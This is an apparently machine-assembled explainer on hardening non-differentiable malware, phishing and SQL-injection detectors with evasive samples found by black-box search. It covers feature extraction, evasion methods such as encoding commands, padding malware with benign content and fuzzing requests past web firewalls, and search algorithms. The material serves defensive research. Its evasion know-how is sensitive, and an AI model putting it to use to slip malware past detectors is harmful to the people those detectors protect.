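# Adversarial training without gradients: hardening non-differentiable detectors with evasive samples found by black-box search

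## Detectors, evasion and ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. A developer finds altered inputs that the current model gets wrong, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. Researchers developed the method on neural networks that classify images. Such inputs are easy to find for these networks because each network has a gradient, which shows how much its error rises or falls as each pixel changes. Attackers deliberately alter malware, hostile web requests and malicious software packages to evade detectors, but many of these detectors have no usable gradient, so their developers have to find evasive inputs by search instead.

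### From an object to a label

A detector is a program that labels an input malicious or benign. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, built one for PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers download shared code. The model cannot process source code directly, so a feature extractor, φ, first converts each package into a fixed-length list of numbers. The list includes how often the code calls each of 215 security-sensitive functions, how many web and IP addresses it contains, how many strings look like encoded text, and how random the characters in its strings are. If an attacker uploads a package whose installation script runs a system command and opens a remote connection to the attacker's machine, the list would show at least one call to a function that runs system commands, and probably an IP address.

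The model turns that list into a score, say 0.93, and the detector compares the score with a threshold τ. Writing z for the package and f for the model, the rule is:

label z malicious if f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, and benign otherwise.

The threshold is separate from the model, so an operator can change it after training to get more or fewer alerts. Montaruli and colleagues did this to serve both PyPI's maintainers and a company's security team with the same detector.

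Other detectors differ mainly in φ. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public malware benchmark, represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers covering its size, byte statistics, headers, signing certificates and 76 string patterns, among other things. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) deals with SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in a web request. Its features come from a web firewall's expert-written rules, 62 of which target this attack, and a model learns how to combine them.

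### Decision trees and tree ensembles

The model behind such a detector is often a set of decision trees. A tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, ending in a leaf that holds a number. For example, a tree might test whether a package contains more than two encoded strings and, if so, whether it runs a system command. A package that meets both conditions reaches a leaf that holds 0.9, and the other leaves hold 0.2 and 0.1. To choose each test, the training algorithm tries many features and cut-off values and keeps the split that best separates malicious from benign examples. It then repeats the process inside each branch.

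A single tree is crude, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data, chooses each split from a random subset of the features, and averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the remaining error of the earlier ones, and adds their outputs. The "gradient" in the name is the slope of the error with respect to the model's *score*. It guides the training of the next tree but doesn't provide the slope with respect to the *input* that attacks on image classifiers use. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used libraries for boosting. The LightGBM detector of Joyce and colleagues used 500 boosting rounds and 64 leaves per tree.

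Security data of this kind is tabular, and each column has its own meaning and scale, unlike the pixels of an image. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that trees did better on medium-sized datasets, even without counting their faster training. That comparison is four years old and may not hold against newer networks. Montaruli and colleagues say they chose trees for being explainable, handling many features and taking less computation to train than deep networks. Combining trees improved their detection rate. At the same false positive rate of 1%, their single decision tree caught 69.14% of malicious packages, their random forest 90.54% and XGBoost 95.27%. GuardDog, an existing tool with hand-written rules, caught 6.63%.

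### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate and then measure the detection rate.

Suppose a team holds back 1,000 benign files and 200 malicious ones from training. It sorts the benign files by score and places the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that the detector flags ten of them, or 1%. If 180 of the malicious files score above that threshold, the detection rate at 1% false positives is 90%. On the *EMBER2024* test set, the LightGBM detector reaches 94.48% by this measure.

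One false alarm per hundred benign inputs is a high rate when attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate. If a million people take the test, about 10,000 healthy people test positive, along with at most 100 who are ill.

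The same arithmetic applies to PyPI. Montaruli and colleagues ran their final detector on 91,949 releases that appeared over 37 days, about 2,500 a day, of which 216 were malicious. They reported results at several thresholds.

| Maximum false positive rate | False alarms | Malicious releases caught | Share of alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 18.7% |
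| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | 68.8% |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to check alerts, and each alert takes about a minute. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would produce some 180 alerts a week, or three hours of checking. At 0.1%, Montaruli and colleagues count 15 minutes a week and conclude that the detector fits the budget. But they count only false alarms, and reviewers must check the real alerts too, which brings the total nearer to 33 minutes. PyPI started a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false positives. The table also shows that when the rate is lowered from 1% to 0.1%, the detector misses almost half of the malicious packages it would have caught.

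Plain accuracy hides all of this. A detector that never flagged anything would have classified 99.8% of these releases correctly, compared with 99.11% for the real detector at its 1% setting. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (another name for the detection rate), and asks researchers to discuss false positives in relation to the number of benign inputs. How low the false-positive rate should be depends on the task. Joyce and colleagues write that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, whereas Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found most machine-learning intrusion detectors still near 1%. Much of the research on hardening reports results at 1%, which makes studies easier to compare but makes detectors look better than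 they would at a lower rate.

### Evasion and the attacker's knowledge

So far nobody has tried to get past the detector. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an evasion attack as one that modifies inputs to an already trained model so as to change its predictions. For malicious software the modification has a further condition attached, because a virus that no longer runs is useless to its owner. The manipulation set, Δ, contains the changes that an attacker may make while the object keeps its function. An evasive sample is a malicious input altered within Δ so that the detector labels it benign, or at least scores it lower. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's task as a search for the shortest sequence of permitted changes T that produces the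 wrong label. With a threshold, the sequence has to satisfy:

f(φ(T(z))) < τ.

The attacker changes the object z, and the detector receives only φ of the changed object. In the PyPI example, the attacker could encode the shell command and decode it when the program runs, or indirectly look up the function that runs commands. The package would do the same harm, but its feature counts would change. When Montaruli and colleagues combined such changes and tuned them against each detector, XGBoost's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 95.27% to 24.30%. Researchers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked malicious inputs that the detector labels benign. Clean performance is the detector's performance on inputs not altered to evade it.

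Malware that evades existing antivirus products also exists outside the laboratory. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. A detector trained on all file types has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9971 on the ordinary test set, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.5722 on the undetected files mixed with the test set's benign files. Part of that drop occurs because benign files far outnumber malicious ones in the second test, which lowers precision. But Joyce and colleagues also tested 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, mixed with the same benign files, and the area was still 0.8992 despite the greater imbalance. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the undetected files themselves.

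How an attacker goes about evasion depends on what the attacker can see. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes the following levels:

- **Full access (white-box).** The attacker knows the training data, the model's structure and its settings. Analysts assume this mainly to test a system against the worst case.
- **Scores only.** The attacker submits inputs and gets back the model's confidence, so a change that lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.88 counts as visible progress.
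- **Labels only.** The attacker learns just "malicious" or "benign", and a change that almost works looks the same as one that does nothing.

NIST classes both score-only and label-only attacks as black-box, and places partial knowledge, such as knowing which features the detector uses but not the model, between these and full access. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, had already tested detectors of malicious PDF files against attackers with different levels of knowledge, using attacks that followed gradients. Attackers outside the laboratory may be less methodical. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, of which 100 turned out to be adversarial. Their makers had cropped, masked and blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

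Dyrmishi and colleagues assume that a defender hardening its own detector has full access to the model and to the training and test data. Unlike an outsider, it can read every score, inspect every tree and submit as many queries as its computers allow. If such a defender still uses a black-box search, it does so because the search needs only outputs and so works without gradients, not because the model is hidden.

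### Adversarial training with gradients

The standard recipe for adversarial training dates from 2014 to 2018, and most later methods still follow its outline. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it computationally practical with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input number by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the model's error. A network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way. After training on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered images, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Networks trained as a control on images with *random* changes of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images, so the benefit came from how the changes were chosen and not simply from more varied training images.

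Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its usual mathematical form. Let w be the model's weights, x an input, y its correct label, L the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and δ the attacker's change. The goal is

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ],

where no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the most damaging permitted change to this input. The outer minimum is the developer's: choose weights for which even that change does little damage. If the loss stays small at the true inner maximum, no permitted change to that input can do much harm. In practice nobody computes the true maximum for a large network, and the guarantee becomes an estimate.

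The usual estimate comes from projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats a small version of the fast gradient step:

x_new = Π( x_current + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the permitted region if it falls outside.

A toy detector with two features gives each input x the score w·x, where w = (2, −1) and a positive score means malicious. The malicious input x = (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.7, and its loss under the common logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.403. The loss rises when the first feature falls and the second grows, so a step of α = 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.4), with a score of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513. Another step would give (0.3, 0.5). If ε is 0.15, that is too far from the start, so the projection moves the point back to (0.35, 0.45), where the score is 0.25 and the loss is 0.576.

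The developer then holds the altered input fixed, keeps the label "malicious", and updates the weights by moving them against the gradient of the loss with respect to w. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become about (2.08, −0.90), and the loss on the altered input drops to 0.545. Training repeats the attack and the update over many batches of data, with each new attack run against the current weights. For smooth functions and exact maxima, Danskin's theorem justifies holding the altered input fixed, even though the worst change depends on the weights. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered inputs still fell steadily.

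For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, their wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. Robustness depended heavily on the quality of the inner search. Networks trained with the one-step method at large ε learned to classify the narrow range of altered images it produced, but had no robustness against PGD. Network size also mattered, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted a single class for every image.

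Robustness has improved since then, but adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the same limit of 8 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under a standard suite of attacks, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. Some of that difference is due to better architectures rather than the training method. Where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the average loss of clean accuracy was between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the permitted change. Adversarial training also takes more computing time, which Dyrmishi and colleagues put at eight to ten times that of normal training for a neural network, even with a gradient to supply each attack step. Montaruli and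 colleagues point out that tree models and many security feature extractors cannot provide such a gradient.

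## Why gradients are unavailable and what replaces them

To lower a detector's score by following a gradient, an attacker or developer has to know how the score responds to each possible change in the file or request. A change reaches the score in three steps: the manipulation itself, feature extraction and the model. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, write the overall gradient as a product with one factor for each step:

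∇ₜ f(φ(h(z, t))) = ∂f/∂φ · ∂φ/∂h · ∂h/∂t

Here z is the original app, t is a list of ones and zeros recording which manipulations the attacker applies, and h is the function that applies them. The product is useless if any factor is zero or undefined. Tree ensembles cause this problem in ∂f/∂φ, feature extractors in ∂φ/∂h, and edits to programs and text in ∂h/∂t. A detector can have one of these forms of non-differentiability without the others, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

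### A tree's output is flat between thresholds

A decision tree with a single split might return 0.9 if a Python package contains more than 2.5 encoded strings and 0.2 otherwise. A package with four encoded strings scores 0.9. Nudging the input to 3.9 or 4.1 doesn't change the score, so the slope there is zero. The slope is also zero everywhere else except at 2.5, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. The sign of zero is zero, so a step of projected gradient descent leaves the input where it is. An attacker could cut the score to 0.2 by removing two encoded strings, but couldn't find that change from the gradient.

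Adding up hundreds of trees produces a staircase with many more steps, still flat between them. Full access to the model does not help an attacker who relies on gradient descent, as *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out, and its experiments show that tree models are nonetheless easily fooled. (An attacker with full access can instead search the tree structure itself, as Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, do leaf by leaf, or find an exact answer by integer programming, the approach of *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015).)

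Estimating the gradient by querying the detector does not solve the problem, because the estimate doesn't show how much the attacker has to change the sample. The usual method nudges one feature by a small amount, divides the change in the loss by the size of the nudge, and repeats this for every feature. Inside a flat stretch, the estimate is still zero. Just below the threshold, it can be very large. For example, at 2.49, a nudge of 0.02 changes the score by 0.7, which gives an estimated slope of 35.

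Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how misleading it can be to test a model with estimated gradients. They trained XGBoost and random forests on four security datasets and attacked them by altering feature values by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over attacks of increasing size. On phishing web addresses, XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.981 without an attack. Its index was 0.980 under ZOO, which estimates gradients by making small changes to the input, so the model looked almost invulnerable. The index was only 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss.

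Too few attempts do not explain why ZOO did worse than Square Attack. ZOO made 980 queries for each perturbation size, against Square Attack's 150, and in a separate test, raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change XGBoost's index. HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels, also did better than ZOO, lowering the index to 0.653.

ZOO worked slightly better against random forests. On the phishing data, the forest's index was 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging, which they say smooths the forest's boundaries. The forest's output still changes in steps, but presumably the steps are smaller and more numerous, so a small change to the input crosses one more often. The results come from single runs on 300 test inputs or fewer, but XGBoost's gap between ZOO and Square Attack exceeds 0.5 on all four datasets. A developer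 who tested XGBoost only with estimated gradients would wrongly conclude that it needed no hardening, and using the same attack to make training samples would mostly produce inputs that the model already classifies correctly.

### Feature extraction runs one way

Replacing the trees with a smoother model solves only part of the problem. Suppose a small web firewall has four rules with weights 3, 2, 2 and 0. It adds up the weights of the rules that fire and flags any request that scores 4 or more, so a malicious request that fires rules 1, 2 and 3 scores 7 and is flagged. ModSecurity, the open-source firewall that *ModSec-AdvLearn* sets out to improve, adds up expert-assigned weights between 2 and 5 in the same way. When a linear model learns the weights instead, some can be zero.

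The gradient of this scoring function with respect to the features is just its weights, and stopping rule 1 from matching would lower the score most. But each rule is a text pattern that either matches the request or doesn't, and most small edits don't change whether it matches. Some do, and in an example from *ModSec-AdvLearn*, a single extra space breaks the match. The step from text to features therefore has the same flat stretches and sudden jumps as a tree, even though the model that uses those features is linear.

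An attacker could try to work backwards by choosing a low-scoring feature vector and then constructing a request that produces it. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) discuss the difficulty of doing this, which they call the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many objects can share one feature vector, and some vectors correspond to no object. In network traffic, for example, the number of packets constrains the number of bytes, so an attack that changes the two independently can describe a connection that could never occur. In the firewall example, many harmless requests trigger no rules, but there may be no request that triggers none and still carries out the attack.

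Removing features tends to be harder than adding them. Android detectors commonly record whether an app contains a given permission, system call or web address as 1 (present) or 0 (absent). McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note in *REPLICANT* (2026) that adding such a feature means adding the corresponding code, whereas removing one may mean deleting something the malware needs.

Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem. An attacker can set each pixel independently, and so can make any change they want to the input. The features a network computes internally are differentiable, so backpropagation can carry the gradient back to the pixels without inverting those features. Pierazzi and colleagues regard software as the hardest case because its feature extraction is typically neither differentiable nor invertible.

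### Manipulations change several features at once

Suppose the attacker can rewrite the request in two ways without changing its effect on the database. Manipulation A stops the request from matching the firewall's rule 1. Manipulation B stops it from matching rule 2 but makes it match rule 4.

| Manipulations applied | Rules that fire | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 7 | Flagged |
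| A | 2, 3 | 4 | Flagged |
| B | 1, 3, 4 | 5 | Flagged |
| A and B | 3, 4 | 2 | Evades |

The attacker may have wanted to switch off only rules 1 and 2, but no combination of A and B does that. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unwanted changes side-effect features. If x is the original feature vector and δ* is the change the attacker wanted, the altered object has features x + δ* + η, where η is the side effect. Here η is harmless to the attacker because rule 4 has a weight of zero.

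Choosing a manipulation by the weight of the feature it targets can fail, because the manipulation may also change other features. Scano and colleagues give an example with three features in which the attacker can make only one manipulation. Hiding the feature with the largest weight looks like the best choice, but it also adds another feature whose weight cancels the gain. A different manipulation that looks less promising lowers the score by 0.5. In real programs the side effects can be extensive. To add one function call, an attacker may have to supply valid parameters and import other code that the function depends on. The same insertion can also have different side effects in different programs, so the attacker generally can't work them out in advance.

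The effects of manipulations also don't add up the way changes to pixels do. Two manipulations may insert the same feature, but a feature that records only presence or absence stays at 1. Order can matter too. Among the seven manipulations in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, one inserts a comment into the database command and another rewrites the text of an existing comment, so if a request has no comments, rewriting does nothing until one has been inserted.

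Developers can sometimes get around this problem with a table of the features that each manipulation adds or removes, although Pierazzi and colleagues considered this generally infeasible. The table replaces the last two factors of the gradient, and multiplying the model's own gradient by it estimates each manipulation's effect, including side effects. Scano and colleagues did this for Drebin, an Android detector whose features are the presence or absence of named components, and they needed only simple string matching to fill in the table. The table would probably be much harder to fill in for features such as the randomness of a file's bytes, which nearly every edit alters slightly. The method also requires a model with a usable gradient, so it doesn't work for tree ensembles.

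### What remains when the model is a neural network

A neural network has a gradient with respect to its inputs, so it avoids the flatness of tree models. But if those inputs are extracted features, as in many malware detectors, the problems with feature extraction and manipulation remain unchanged.

Some networks, such as the well-known MalConv, read a file's raw bytes instead of hand-designed features. Unlike pixels, bytes with nearby values, such as 64 and 65, don't necessarily have similar meanings. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes bytes as "discrete and non-ordinal". MalConv therefore starts with a lookup table that replaces each of the 256 possible byte values with a list of eight numbers. The network is differentiable with respect to those eight numbers, but not with respect to the bytes themselves.

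In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) used rounding to work around the lookup that turns each byte into eight numbers. They computed the gradient with respect to those numbers, drew a line in the direction that lowers the malware score, and picked the byte value whose eight numbers lay closest to the line. Changing a single byte in the wrong place can break a program, so they altered only bytes appended to the end of the file. With 10,000 such bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, the attack evaded MalConv in 60% of cases, while random bytes had little effect. They also found that the gradient was much larger at the start of the file, where edits are more likely to damage the program. The gradient was therefore useful here, but only in the small part of the file where edits were safe and simple.

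Gradient-based adversarial training can fail even when the detector is differentiable. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a neural network used in a commercial antivirus product. The network reads text reports of what a program did when it ran in an isolated test environment, including the files it opened and the system functions it called. They could compute gradients easily, but the modified reports rarely corresponded to a program that could exist, so they used a search that makes only permitted changes.

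### The replacement objective

*ModSec-AdvLearn* states the goal of hardening in a form that doesn't assume any of the missing slopes:

min over w of max over δᵢ ∈ Δ of Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f_w(φ(h(zᵢ, δᵢ))))

Here zᵢ is the i-th request in the training data, and δᵢ is a choice of manipulations from the set Δ, including where to apply them and what text to insert. The function h applies these manipulations to zᵢ and returns a real request. The feature extractor φ, the model f_w, the loss L and the correct label yᵢ are as before, and Σᵢ adds up the losses over the training data. As in ordinary adversarial training, the attacker chooses each δᵢ to maximize the loss, and the developer chooses w to minimize the sum of those maximum losses. For a tree ensemble, w stands for all the splits and leaf values.

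Each request has its own δᵢ, so maximising the sum means finding the worst manipulation for each request separately. The formula also covers benign requests, but *ModSec-AdvLearn* manipulates only malicious ones, because nobody needs to disguise a benign request.

The objective of Mądry and colleagues adds δ, a list of small numbers, directly to the input, so the model receives x + δ. Here δ is an editing instruction, and the model receives φ(h(z, δ)), the features of an object that somebody could send. For the four-rule firewall, an attacker allowed to flip any three features could bring the score down to 0, but the real attacker can't, because neither A nor B affects rule 3. Training against an attacker with that freedom would prepare the firewall for a request that these manipulations cannot produce.

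The inner maximum is easy to find in this example. Under the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−(score − 4))), the four rows of the table have losses of 0.049, 0.693, 0.313 and 2.127, so the worst case is A and B together. Finding it took four edits, four passes through the rules and no derivatives, and the same method would have worked with a random forest in place of the weighted sum. Real manipulation sets are too large to list, because an attacker can insert a comment in many places and fill it with any text. Developers therefore have to search, and failing to find an evasive sample doesn't prove that none exists.

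Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search. A gradient-driven search computes which features should change, then uses an approximate inverse of φ to look for manipulations that come close to those changes. A problem-driven search starts with random edits to the object and uses the resulting scores to decide which to keep and develop. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that manipulations of real objects can get no feedback from inside the model, which would leave only the second kind. The table built by Scano and colleagues shows that this claim is too strong, but it is correct that a tree ensemble provides no gradients.

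Features can still help rule out attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects can succeed only if some change to the feature vector, within the domain's limits on features, would also succeed. A developer who can show that no such change exists doesn't need to search through real files. Finding such a change doesn't prove that a real attack exists, because the changed feature vector may match no real object.

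Searching can be slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed attacks in three fields. Against a malware detector, editing real Windows programs took 45.3 seconds per adversarial example, 22,650 times as long as the 0.002 seconds needed to alter the features with projected gradient descent. Against text classifiers, replacing words with synonyms took only about four to five times as long as an unrealistic attack.

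### Four conditions on realistic manipulations

The objective depends on what the developer puts into Δ. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that a manipulated object T(z) must meet.

The first is *available transformations*, which means that the change must be one an attacker could make automatically with the tools and access they would have. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, for instance, let the attacker add entries to any part of a program's behaviour report and replace most kinds of entry, such as file names. They don't allow removing entries, because that would require rewriting the program's source code.

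*Preserved semantics* means that the transformed object T(z) still does what the original z did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so z and T(z) count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a set. This condition can miss differences in behavior that the tests don't cover.

*Plausibility* requires the object to look ordinary to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically and often needs human judges. How much it matters depends on who would inspect the object. For example, if PyPI's reviewers read only the packages that a detector flags, a person may never read a package that evades the detector.

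*Robustness to preprocessing* requires the change to survive any cleaning done before the object reaches the model. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected cleaning step A, such as deleting code that never runs. Several of the firewall manipulations look fragile because they alter letter case, spacing and comments. A firewall that standardised all three before applying its rules would undo them.

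Researchers disagree about how well existing attacks meet the second condition. Many attacks on Android detectors copy pieces of benign apps into malware. McFadden and colleagues treat this as preserving the malware's behaviour, because it only adds code. Scano and colleagues report that the copied pieces bring in so many dependencies that the altered apps often fail to build or run properly. They also criticise earlier studies for checking little more than whether an app installed and started, even though malicious code often runs unseen in the background. Their test runs the original and altered apps on a physical device and compares the system functions that each one calls. They argue that, by this stricter standard, earlier studies overestimated how often their attacks succeeded. Broken samples would also affect hardening, because a developer who retrains on them as malware teaches the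 detector to recognise programs that can't do any harm.

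## Finding evasive samples by black-box search

Black-box searches work by trial and error, using each score or label to decide what to try next. They differ mainly in how many variants they keep and how they choose the next change. Researchers have used them on web requests, phishing pages, PDF files, Windows programs and Python packages.

### Greedy search

The simplest useful method tries every available change, keeps the best one and repeats:

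```
input: malicious object z, manipulation set Δ, threshold τ, query budget Q

best  ← z
score ← f(φ(z))
while score ≥ τ and queries so far < Q:
    for each manipulation m in Δ:
        candidate ← m(best)
        query the detector for f(φ(candidate))
    take the candidate with the lowest score
    if that score is lower than the current score:
        best, score ← the candidate and its score
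    else:
        stop
return best
```

The four-rule firewall flags any request that scores 4 or more, and the original malicious request scores 7. In the first round, manipulation A lowers the score to 4 and manipulation B lowers it to 5, so the search keeps A. The firewall still flags a score of 4, so the search runs a second round. Applying A again changes nothing, but adding B lowers the score to 2, and the search stops. It has made five queries, including one for the original request and one for repeating A.

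Greedy search fails when changes help only in combination. Suppose rule 4 had a weight of 1 instead of 0, and the attacker had two different manipulations, C and D. C inserts a comment, which triggers rule 4 and raises the score to 8. D rewrites a comment so that rules 1 and 3 no longer match, but it does nothing until the request contains a comment. Together they would bring the score to 3, but the search never tries the combination because neither change lowers the score by itself. It is stuck in a local minimum, where no single change lowers the score although a combination would.

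### Mutation fuzzing

Software testers use fuzzing to find bugs by feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Demetrio and Costa (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, used the same idea to get SQL injection past web firewalls that rely on machine learning. Their search keeps requests in a queue ordered by the firewall's score, lowest first. It repeatedly takes the first request, changes it at random, queries the firewall to score the new version, and adds that version to the queue, until a request scores at or below the threshold. The changes either alter the appearance of the database command, such as its letter case, spacing, comments and notation for numbers, or add conditions that don't affect the result.

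Extracting features takes much longer than changing the text, so the program creates several mutants at a time and scores them in parallel. To save memory, it keeps only mutants that score lower than their parent. Older requests stay in the queue, so the search can return to one if it can't improve the newest. But it never accepts a change that raises the score, so it would miss the combination of C and D unless it happened to apply both in one step. Demetrio and Costa acknowledge that the search can get stuck for this reason, though it still evaded every machine-learning firewall they tested.

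To test whether the scores helped, Demetrio and Costa compared one guided run with the best result from 100 runs that made random changes and ignored the scores. The difference was clearest on SQLiGoT, a family of four detectors that represent a query as a graph of neighbouring tokens. Random changes had a negligible chance of evading these detectors, but the guided search succeeded with some extra effort. They explain that the score stays high across a wide region around the original request, and random changes rarely lead out of it. All the runs started from the same request, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benefit varies from one attack to another.

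Choosing changes at random can also waste queries, as the greedy search did when it repeated A. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) reduced this waste in an attack on phishing-page detectors by treating one-time and repeatable changes differently. Eleven of their changes are one-time. For example, a web page can hide an element in several ways, and once the search switches to one the detector doesn't check, switching again has no effect. Five others are repeatable, such as inserting ten more invisible links. Repeating this can help because the detectors compare the number of internal links with the number of external ones, and the attacker doesn't know in advance how many to add.

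The search first tries each one-time change in turn and keeps it if the score falls. It then runs several rounds in which it tries each repeatable change on the current page and keeps the best result if that lowers the score. For a budget of Q queries, the number of rounds is

R = (Q − one-time changes) / repeatable changes = (36 − 11) / 5 = 5.

On 100 phishing pages, a random forest with the full set of features caught 97% at a 1% false positive rate. An earlier attack, which inserted 50 hidden links without querying the detector, lowered the detection rate only to 96%. The one-time changes lowered it to 53%, and the repeatable ones lowered it to zero, using about 30 queries in all. The detection rates of the other five detectors in the study also fell to zero.

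This search uses its whole budget even after the page has crossed the threshold, so the final sample may score far below the threshold. Its weakness is that if none of the five changes lowers the score, the next round tries the same five changes on the same page and will probably fail too.

Montaruli and colleagues later used this search to produce samples for hardening their PyPI detector. The search encodes strings and rewrites function calls only once, but it can repeatedly add code that does nothing, because the amount needed to evade detection isn't known beforehand. The altered packages bypassed existing detectors with a success rate of 87.42%.

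### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm works on a population of variants. In each generation, it scores them, keeps the most promising, and alters those at random to produce the next generation. Some versions also combine parts of two variants. A change that looks bad at first can survive for a while if enough other variants score worse, which can help the search escape a local minimum. However, scoring each variant requires a query.

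*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) presents EvadeML, a black-box search for evasive variants of malicious PDF files. A PDF contains a tree of objects, such as pages and scripts, and EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps them. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) consider EvadeML stronger than most attacks on PDF detectors, which only insert content.

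Deleting an object may remove the attack, so EvadeML opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records whether the malicious behaviour still occurs. It also sends each variant to the detector. It replaces broken variants with other variants or with the original file. The search stops when a working variant gets past the detector, or after a fixed number of generations.

*Poster: Automatically Evading Classifiers*, a short account of the same system, gives the formula for choosing variants. For PDFrate, a random forest whose score runs from 0 to 1, it is

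fitness(x) = (0.5 − score(x)) × oracle(x),

where the oracle is the sandbox's verdict. A working file that scores 0.9 has a fitness of −0.4, and a working file that scores 0.3 has a fitness of 0.2 and evades the detector. If the oracle returns 1 for working files and 0 for broken ones, every broken file has a fitness of zero and outranks the working file at −0.4. The search therefore has to remove broken files separately, as EvadeML does.

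EvadeML found working evasive versions of all 500 malicious PDFs in the study, both for PDFrate and for Hidost, a detector designed to resist evasion. The 500 did not include files that the PDF-editing library was unable to take apart and rebuild. To save time, Xu and colleagues stored sequences of changes that had worked on one file and tried them first on others.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, avoided the sandbox by adding only content that never runs. Their search, GAMMA, copies pieces of benign programs into malware. Each member of its population is a list s of 75 fractions, one for each available piece, so an entry of 0.4 means "copy 40% of this piece". GAMMA tries to minimise

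F(s) = f(φ(z ⊕ s)) + λ · C(s),

where z ⊕ s is the malware with the added content and C(s) is the amount of that content. A larger λ makes the search favour smaller files over lower scores.

GAMMA starts with ten random lists. In each generation, it keeps the ten best lists from the old and new ones combined. It then creates new lists by joining the first part of one to the last part of another and changing a few entries at random. It stops when it runs out of queries or has made no progress for more than five generations.

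GAMMA cut the share of malware caught by a detector built from gradient-boosted trees from about 95% to 14%, using 500 queries and a very small λ. This added an average of 1,227 KB per file, to malware that averaged 343 KB. At the largest λ that Demetrio and colleagues report, GAMMA added only 356 KB, but the detector still caught 57%. Adding random bytes had little effect, so the benign content mattered and not just the extra size. GAMMA can only add content, so it can't remove a telltale string or function call that the detector already recognises.

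### Monte Carlo tree search

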